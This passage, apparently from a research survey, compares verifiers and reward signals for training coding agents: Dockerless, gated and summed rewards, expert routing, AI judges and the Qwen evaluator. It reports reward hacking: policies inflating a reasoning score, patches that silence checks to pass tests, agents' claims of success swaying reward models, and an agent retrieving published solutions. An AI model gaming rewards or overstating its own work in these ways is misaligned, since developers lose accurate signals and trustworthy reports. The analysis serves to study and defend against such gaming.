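In one example from the plotting library matplotlib, a candidate patch fixed a colour setting differently from the developers. An earlier verifier gave the patch a score of 0.035. Dockerless gave it 0.996 after its agents confirmed that the fix applied to both the x and y axes, and the patch passed the tests.

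On 500 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks, half of them correct, Dockerless had an AUC of 0.810, compared with 0.667 for the best earlier open-source verifier. GPT-5.4, which was also given the reference patch but did not search the repository, had 0.759. The search accounts for only a small part of the gain over the earlier verifier, because Dockerless reached 0.783 even when it asked no questions. Its training and the reference patch probably explain much of the rest.

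Zeng and colleagues then used Dockerless to train a 9-billion-parameter model. They first fine-tuned it on the 4,000 attempts that Dockerless scored highest out of 16,000, then continued with reinforcement learning:

| Training (% of tasks resolved) | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 59.6 | 41.3 | 32.3 |
| Fine-tuning on attempts chosen by Dockerless | 60.6 | 47.7 | 35.3 |
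| The same, then reinforcement learning with Dockerless | 62.0 | 50.0 | 35.2 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning with tests | 62.4 | 51.3 | 35.7 |

On every benchmark, reinforcement learning with Dockerless came within 1.3 points of reinforcement learning with tests. Fine-tuning on all 16,000 attempts brought no improvement, so the choice of attempts mattered too. But models fine-tuned on attempts made in full environments scored 7 points higher in Rust and 13 points higher in C. Zeng and colleagues suggest this is because an agent sees compiler errors only in a working environment, though two languages are not enough to establish it.

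Dockerless removes a fixed amount of work per task but makes each check take more work. Scoring a patch took about three minutes on average, which added little to the total time because the agent had already spent an average of 38 minutes on its attempt.

The method still depends on tests to label the patches in its training data, which covered 3,700 issues. Zeng and colleagues took these issues and labelled patches from public collections. At Fu and colleagues' prices, building 3,700 environments would cost between $73,000 and $600,000, but a developer would have to do it only once.

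Dockerless also needs a reference patch for every issue it scores, so it can't score attempts at bugs that nobody has fixed. It could be most useful for the many old fixes that came without tests.

A reward model trained on test results also learns the tests' mistakes. Zeng and colleagues had a stronger model, GLM-5, write example judgements and kept only those that matched the test results. If CodeStory's patch had been in the data, this rule would have discarded a judgement that found the fault and kept one that missed it. The AUC figures have the same weakness because they also treat the test results as correct.

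### Costs that the price leaves out

A faulty task can waste far more than its purchase price, because a policy may attempt it many times before anyone notices the fault. Barber and Denain cite an estimate from Mechanize, a company that sells environments, of about $2,400 in computing per task. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* starts with attempts of about 100,000 tokens, which cost $1.50 each at Grok 4's price, and assumes that attempts will become five times as long within a year. At $7.50 each, $2,400 pays for 320 attempts. A developer who makes only 100 attempts at $1.50 each spends $150.

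The cost of computing per task determines whether carefully made tasks are worth their price. As another illustration, suppose 30% of $200 tasks are faulty, roughly the rate OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 5% of $1,000 tasks. With $2,400 of computing per task, each sound task costs $2,600 / 0.70 = $3,714 from the cheap supplier and $3,400 / 0.95 = $3,579 from the careful one. With $150 of computing, the costs are $500 and $1,211, so the cheap supplier is better. Mechanize's argument therefore holds only when training on each task is expensive, or when wrong labels harm the policy enough to justify the higher price.

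Finding faults before training requires audits, which use the most expensive labels. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. If each review took an hour at $100, the audit would have cost at least $82,800, or $600 per task.

Small audits are cheaper but reveal less. In SWE-Cycle, a second researcher rechecked 48 of the 946 cases without seeing the first verdict and found one error. That result is consistent with a true error rate anywhere from under 1% to about 11%. A kind of fault that affects one label in twenty would appear only two or three times in a random sample of 48.

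Managing annotators adds to the cost. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that finding experts was easier than supervising them, and one worried about contractors using language models to do the work. A developer could then pay $100 an hour for labels written by a language model and mistake their agreement with an AI judge for independent confirmation.

Labels also lose value as the policy improves. Once a policy succeeds in about 70% of its attempts at a task, a lab may drop the task and move on to harder ones, according to one of Barber and Denain's interviewees. This limits how many labels the developer can spread an environment's cost over. Until then, the same tests can label each new policy's attempts, whereas engineers have to judge every new patch. Labeling ten attempts from each of five successive policies would cost $1,005 in total with the $1,000 environment and $7,500 with the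 three engineers.

The selection of tasks may go out of date sooner than the environments. Fu and colleagues spent $576,000 on sampling attempts and selecting tasks of the right difficulty for GLM-4.7. A much stronger model would solve many of those tasks every time, so a developer training one would have to pay for a new selection, perhaps from the same 45,320 environments.

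## How can the signals be combined?

A developer who has paid for a test environment often has another signal, such as a reward model's score or a few hours of an engineer's time. How much the second signal adds depends largely on which one takes priority when they conflict.

### Tests as a gate

With a gate, the second signal counts only for outputs that pass the first. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, a method they first called Posterior-GRPO, used a gate to reward a model's reasoning as well as its code. The policy writes out its reasoning and then a program, and earns

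reward = f + t + t × q

where f is 1 if the answer has the required format, t is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise, and q is a reward model's score for the reasoning, between 0 and 1. A failing program earns nothing for its reasoning. When every program in a group passes, tests alone would give them equal rewards, but q still separates them.

The reward model learned from artificial pairs. A language model wrote reasoning for a coding problem, then an improved version and one with a deliberate flaw, such as a false statement or a missing step. On 219 pairs that Fan and colleagues checked by hand, the reward model picked the better reasoning only 62.6% of the time. Even so, a 7-billion-parameter policy trained with the gate averaged 58.5% on coding benchmarks, compared with 54.9% for one trained without the reasoning score.

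Fan and colleagues then removed the gate and added q to every reward. q rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 training steps, while the policy's results on new problems stopped improving. Weighting q by the share of tests passed worked better than plain addition but not as well as the gate.

When the scores were simply added, a passing program still earned more than a failing one, however good the reasoning, as long as both answers were in the right format. SWE-RM's hybrid reward works in much the same way, and it worked well. The results probably differ because the scores measure different things. SWE-RM predicts whether a patch works, so among failed attempts it can favour those that come close. A policy can raise a reasoning score by writing a more convincing explanation of the same broken program. A gate therefore suits secondary qualities, such as clear reasoning or readable code, better than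 it suits predictions of correctness.

The gate gives no guidance when every attempt fails. Fan and colleagues also tried a graded mechanical reward: 1 for passing all tests, −0.3 for failing one, −0.6 for crashing and −1 for not compiling. On the LiveCodeBench benchmark, the graded reward alone reached 24.1%, the gate alone 25.3% and the two together 27.1%. However, the combination did slightly worse than either alone on the hardest problems, where guidance on failed attempts matters most.

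Using tests as a gate also carries their errors into the combined signal. Both SymPy patches pass, so the choice between them would depend on the second signal, and CodeStory's might well score higher on simplicity. An unfair test would exclude a correct patch before the comparison.

### The scaling problem in sums

According to Masud and colleagues, published work on software tasks commonly combines signals by adding them with fixed weights. They call this fragile because the signals differ in scale, noise and reliability.

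The scores of a pairwise reward model have no fixed unit. Suppose the learned scores for 16 attempts have a standard deviation of 3, and 2 of the attempts pass the tests. The test results (0 or 1) then have a standard deviation of 0.33. If a developer adds the two signals, the learned score varies nine times as much as the test result. A failing patch with a learned score of 4 gets a reward of 4, while a passing patch with a learned score of 2 gets only 3. The group advantage doesn't correct this, because it rescales the total after the addition. The policy would mostly learn to raise the learned score.

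Dividing each signal by its own standard deviation before adding them puts the signals on a common scale, though Masud and colleagues found that papers rarely report doing so. A failing patch can still outscore a passing one. If half of the attempts pass, the rescaled test results are 1 for a pass and −1 for a failure. A failing patch whose learned score is 2.5 standard deviations above average then totals 1.5, while a passing patch with an average learned score totals 1. Masud and colleagues recommend treating correctness as a constraint that no other reward can offset, and reporting how much the results change with the weights given to the signals.

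Signals can also overlap. A program that passes all its tests must also have valid syntax, compile and run, so rewarding each stage separately partly counts the same success several times. *CorrGRPO* (2026) describes a way to normalise rewards that accounts for their correlations. Across four model sizes, it raised average coding benchmark scores by 0.8 to 4.2 points over the standard method. The rewards were mechanical checks, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would restrain a learned score.

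### One signal as a filter for another

Developers can apply a filter earlier, when they choose training data. For the reward model in *ACECODER* (2025), the developers sampled 16 programs for each coding question and formed preference pairs from the programs' test pass rates. Only 37% of the questions (46,618) produced a usable pair, but these yielded about 300,000 pairs. In reinforcement learning, the developers could then use either the reward model or a reward of 1 for passing every test.

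Filtering can also work in the other direction, with judges removing misleading test results. To build their 219 pairs, Fan and colleagues first sorted programs by whether they passed their tests. But a program based on sound reasoning can fail because of a missing import, and one based on flawed reasoning can pass by luck. GPT-4o then checked whether the reasoning was sound and whether the code followed it, and two of the researchers independently reviewed the remaining cases (kappa 0.77).

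The policy can still exploit the filter's mistakes if the reward model has learned them, but it can't exploit the filter directly because it never receives a reward from it. In the SymPy case, two patches that pass every test would not form a pair, so the wrong one would not be recorded as the winner. But CodeStory's patch could still be recorded as the winner over one that fails.

### Why tests and a learned score work better together

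The clearest gain from combining signals comes from choosing among finished patches. Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, drew 26 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified from a 32-billion-parameter policy and compared ways of choosing one:

| Method | Tasks resolved (%) |
|---|---|
| Single attempt | 34.4 |
| Learned score | 42.8 |
| Generated and existing tests | 43.7 |
| Both | 51.0 |
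| Perfect choice | 64.4 |

For the tests, a specially trained agent wrote scripts that tried to reproduce each bug, and the project's existing tests ruled out patches that broke other features. The learned score came from a reward model that, like SWE-RM, read the whole trajectory and answered YES or NO. To combine them, Jain and colleagues kept only the patches with the highest learned scores and ranked those by

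total = number of generated tests passed + learned score

The learned score lies between 0 and 1, so it mainly breaks ties between patches that pass the same number of tests.

Ties were common because, on most tasks, fewer than 20% of the generated tests distinguished the top-ranked correct patches from the top-ranked incorrect ones. On a small share of tasks, up to 10% of the tests were misleading, passing incorrect patches and failing correct ones. Keeping only the patches with high learned scores limits the damage from such tests. Without that step, the combination resolved 49.8% of tasks.

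The learned score had a different weakness, because it relied heavily on the agent's comments about its own work, which can't affect the result of a test. When the reward model read only the final patch, selection performance fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. In one failed attempt at another SymPy bug, the reward model's attention was highest where the agent said that it had reproduced the issue and that the fix worked.

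Adding tests helped more than adding attempts. Going from 16 attempts to 21 raised the combined result from 47.6% to 48.4%, while five more runs of the test-writing agent instead raised it to 49.3% and usually cost less.

Combining the signals also helped a stronger policy. *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents* (Jain, 2026) reports that DeepSWE, an agent trained only on test results, resolved 42.2% of tasks in one attempt and 59% when this kind of selection chose among 16 attempts. Tests may add less to a better scorer, since SWE-RM alone later beat two systems that relied on generated tests. The two signals can still miss the same flaw. If the test-writing agent worked only from the SymPy bug report, both patches would probably pass its tests, and both agents would truthfully report that the error was gone.

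### Sending the hard items to experts

Experts could catch such faults, but a developer has to decide which items to show them. *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance* (Yang, Tar and colleagues, 2019) describes an early experiment with about 5,000 abstracts of medical trials in which lay workers had marked the phrases describing treatments. The researchers trained a model to flag sentences that lay workers would probably label badly. Medical experts then relabelled the 1,000 abstracts with the most sentences the model had flagged and 1,000 random ones, for $3,000 in total.

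| Labels used for training | F1 |
|---|---|
| Lay workers only | 65.3 |
| Experts on random abstracts, lay workers on the rest | 68.3 |
| Experts on hard abstracts, lay workers on the rest | 70.3 |
| Experts on both sets, lay workers on the rest | 70.6 |

F1 combines the share of the model's marked phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases that it finds. When added to lay workers' labels, expert labels on the 600 hardest abstracts helped about as much as labels on 1,000 random ones. The hard abstracts made a slightly worse training set than the random ones when used alone, so their value came from filling gaps in the lay workers' labels.

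Disagreement among the lay workers was only weakly related to difficulty (a correlation of about 0.3), perhaps because people who lack the same knowledge can miss the same phrase. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, used disagreement among language models instead. Six models from different companies sorted tutors' remarks in mathematics lessons into 30 categories, following a codebook, which is a written set of labelling rules. For each remark, He and colleagues calculated

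disagreement = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c / log₂ 6

where p_c is the share of models that chose category c. The result is 0 if all the models agree, 0.39 if they split three to three between two categories, and 1 if they all differ.

Two experts each labelled 60 disputed remarks and explained their choices, which took just under three hours per person. A language model used their answers to rewrite the codebook. With the new rules, the six models' combined labels matched the experts' on 64.9% of 4,032 other remarks, compared with 53.4% for the first draft of the codebook and 57.8% for the version the experts had refined over six months. Agreement showed no consistent change when a language model revised the draft without the experts (53.1%), and reached only 53.7% when experts edited the model's proposals.

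The effort was greater than three hours, because the experts had already spent those six months working with similar material. He and colleagues also didn't compare disputed remarks with random ones, so the gain may come more from the experts' explanations than from the choice of cases. Yang and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that the choice of cases matters.

In software, the rubric or instructions for an AI judge serve the same purpose as the codebook. An engineer who explains what is wrong with CodeStory's patch could give the judge a rule about suppressed checks to apply to thousands of patches. But the engineer will never see the patch if every model accepts it, so experts should also get a random sample of the items on which models agree.

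### Extending a verified core

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, stretched human effort much further. They collected 40 million preference pairs, mostly comparisons of chat answers, and worked in rounds:

1. People check the labels of a core set, using search engines for facts and having a language model run any code.
2. Language models label more pairs, with similar human-checked pairs in their prompts as examples.
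3. A reward model trains on the models' labels, and the researchers test it on the human-checked ones.
4. The researchers find unlabelled pairs similar to those the reward model got wrong and label them in the next round.

Eight rounds produced about a million pairs. Reward models filtered the existing labels on the remaining pairs, and language models relabelled many of the doubtful ones. The final training set had 26 million pairs. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on it averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times as large.

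Liu and colleagues compared parts of the method using data from the first round. The reward model's average score rose by 0.1 points when language models checked the labels without human examples, and by 2.3 points when humans checked them. Adding similar human-checked examples to the models' prompts raised the score by 0.9 points compared with unaided model labels.

Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the score by 0.4 points, while those with detailed guidance and outside tools improved it by 3.2 points. Paying for human labels may therefore bring little benefit if annotators have no means of checking the answers.

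The automatic stage discards some pairs that conflict with the reward models, so it can remove examples that would correct a mistake those models share. Models that reason before they answer can also judge code better. On the coding pairs of JudgeBench, a benchmark of hard comparisons, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 78.6%, while OpenAI's o3-mini scored 100% at its high reasoning setting.

### Labels from AI judges

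AI judges can label thousands of outputs quickly, follow the same written instructions each time, and often judge better than non-experts. They can also score qualities that tests don't measure.

The objection is that a judge tends to repeat the mistakes in whatever trained it. A judge trained on test results may accept patches that silence a check, and one trained on people's votes may favour code that looks tidy. If a reward model learns from such a judge and a policy then trains on the reward model, the mistake reaches the policy even though no person endorsed it. Adding judges helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ. In support of this objection, unaided model labels produced only a tiny gain in Liu and colleagues' experiment, and unaided codebook revision failed in He and colleagues'.

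However, a judge can be more accurate than its training labels if it gets evidence that the labelers lacked. Running the code made Findeis and colleagues' judges far more accurate on hard problems, and human-checked examples helped Liu and colleagues' models. An AI judge's label is therefore most credible when the judge has run or looked up something that could have changed its verdict. In the SymPy case, the judge would have to read the two library functions or try an imaginary coordinate, rather than only compare the patches.

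### An evaluator for long tasks

Sometimes the judge has to create most of the evidence itself. When an agent builds a whole software project from a written description, full test coverage could require hundreds of tests, and different designs can fail in different ways. For such tasks, *The Verification Horizon* describes an evaluator agent that turns the description into a checklist of required functions, checks the project against each item, and reports an overall score and the share of items passed.

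The Qwen Team tried the evaluator on 104 tasks that did have test suites, with up to four finished projects per task from various models. Selection accuracy is how often the evaluator's favourite also had the best test score. The average loss is how far the favourite's test score fell below the best one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The team wrote each version of the instructions to fix a problem with the one before:

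| Version | Main change to the instructions | Selection accuracy (%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | Run tests instead of only reading code | 57.9 | 0.086 |
| v2 | Also test the whole program from end to end | 63.9 | 0.088 |
| v3 | Don't repair the code, reuse its tests or excuse its failures | 62.4 | 0.081 |
| v4 | Read only the code needed for the evaluation | 67.4 | 0.089 |
| v5 | Follow long lists of banned commands and extra procedures | 59.6 | 0.098 |

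The team concludes that moderately detailed instructions help, while too many overwhelm the model. That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the accuracy figures suggest. The rise to 67.4% is a difference of about ten tasks, and the fall to 59.6% is a difference of about eight. In a later comparison, Qwen 3.6 Plus, apparently the same model, scored 62.6% with the v4 instructions. The average loss was no lower with v4 than with v1, so the evaluator picked the best project more often but lost more when it missed. The team also chose v4 based on the same tasks it used to report the result.

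The team prefers the overall score to the checklist because it found that the overall score correlated more strongly with test results. This is true for v4 and v5, but for the first three versions the share of checklist items passed correlated more strongly.

The best model for the evaluator depends on how the evaluator is used. With the v4 instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest selection accuracy, at 70.4%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro had the lowest, at 54.5%. But the projects DeepSeek rated at least 8 had a slightly higher average test score than those Qwen 3.7 Plus rated at least 8, even though Qwen had chosen the best project much more often. Filtering only requires the accepted projects to be good, while reinforcement learning requires the whole ranking to be right.

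The team then used the evaluator to filter training data. A model fine-tuned on 9,139 selected trajectories scored 23.5, compared with 21.6 for one trained on the same number of random trajectories. Training on all 19,050 scored higher, at 24.8, but required more training. The 1.9-point gain from selected over random trajectories is uncertain, because the score of the model trained on all of them moved by 2 to 4 points between successive checkpoints.

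### Does every fixed reward stop working?

The Qwen Team argues that no fixed reward can stay effective as policies improve, so developers have to keep improving the verifier too. For example, its coding agent passed the tests in 60.0% of training attempts overall, but in 72.3% of those where it retrieved the published solution. It did this in only 4.3% of attempts, but training on test results alone would tend to make it more common.

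The evidence doesn't establish the claim as a general rule. The team cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide a non-trivial property of the behaviour of every possible program, but a verifier for a particular set of tasks doesn't have to do that. The team didn't compare a policy trained against a fixed evaluator with one trained against an evaluator that kept improving. Its experiment on shortcuts compared a regularly updated monitor with no monitor, so it doesn't show how much the updates contributed.

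A reward can also stop being useful even if the policy doesn't exploit it, because a policy that passes every test on its training tasks has nothing left to learn from them. Harder tasks fix this, and they may not need a new kind of verifier. For example, a sound proof checker with a well-chosen theorem stays correct no matter how capable the policy becomes. The MBPP study that Gupta and Joshi cite shows that even imperfect tests don't always get worse with use.

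The team's argument is strongest for learned scorers and AI judges, because a policy can gradually learn to produce outputs that they overrate. Updating them requires new labels from a source that the policy hasn't learned to exploit. For hidden faults like the one in CodeStory's patch, that source will often have to be an engineer who reads the surrounding code.
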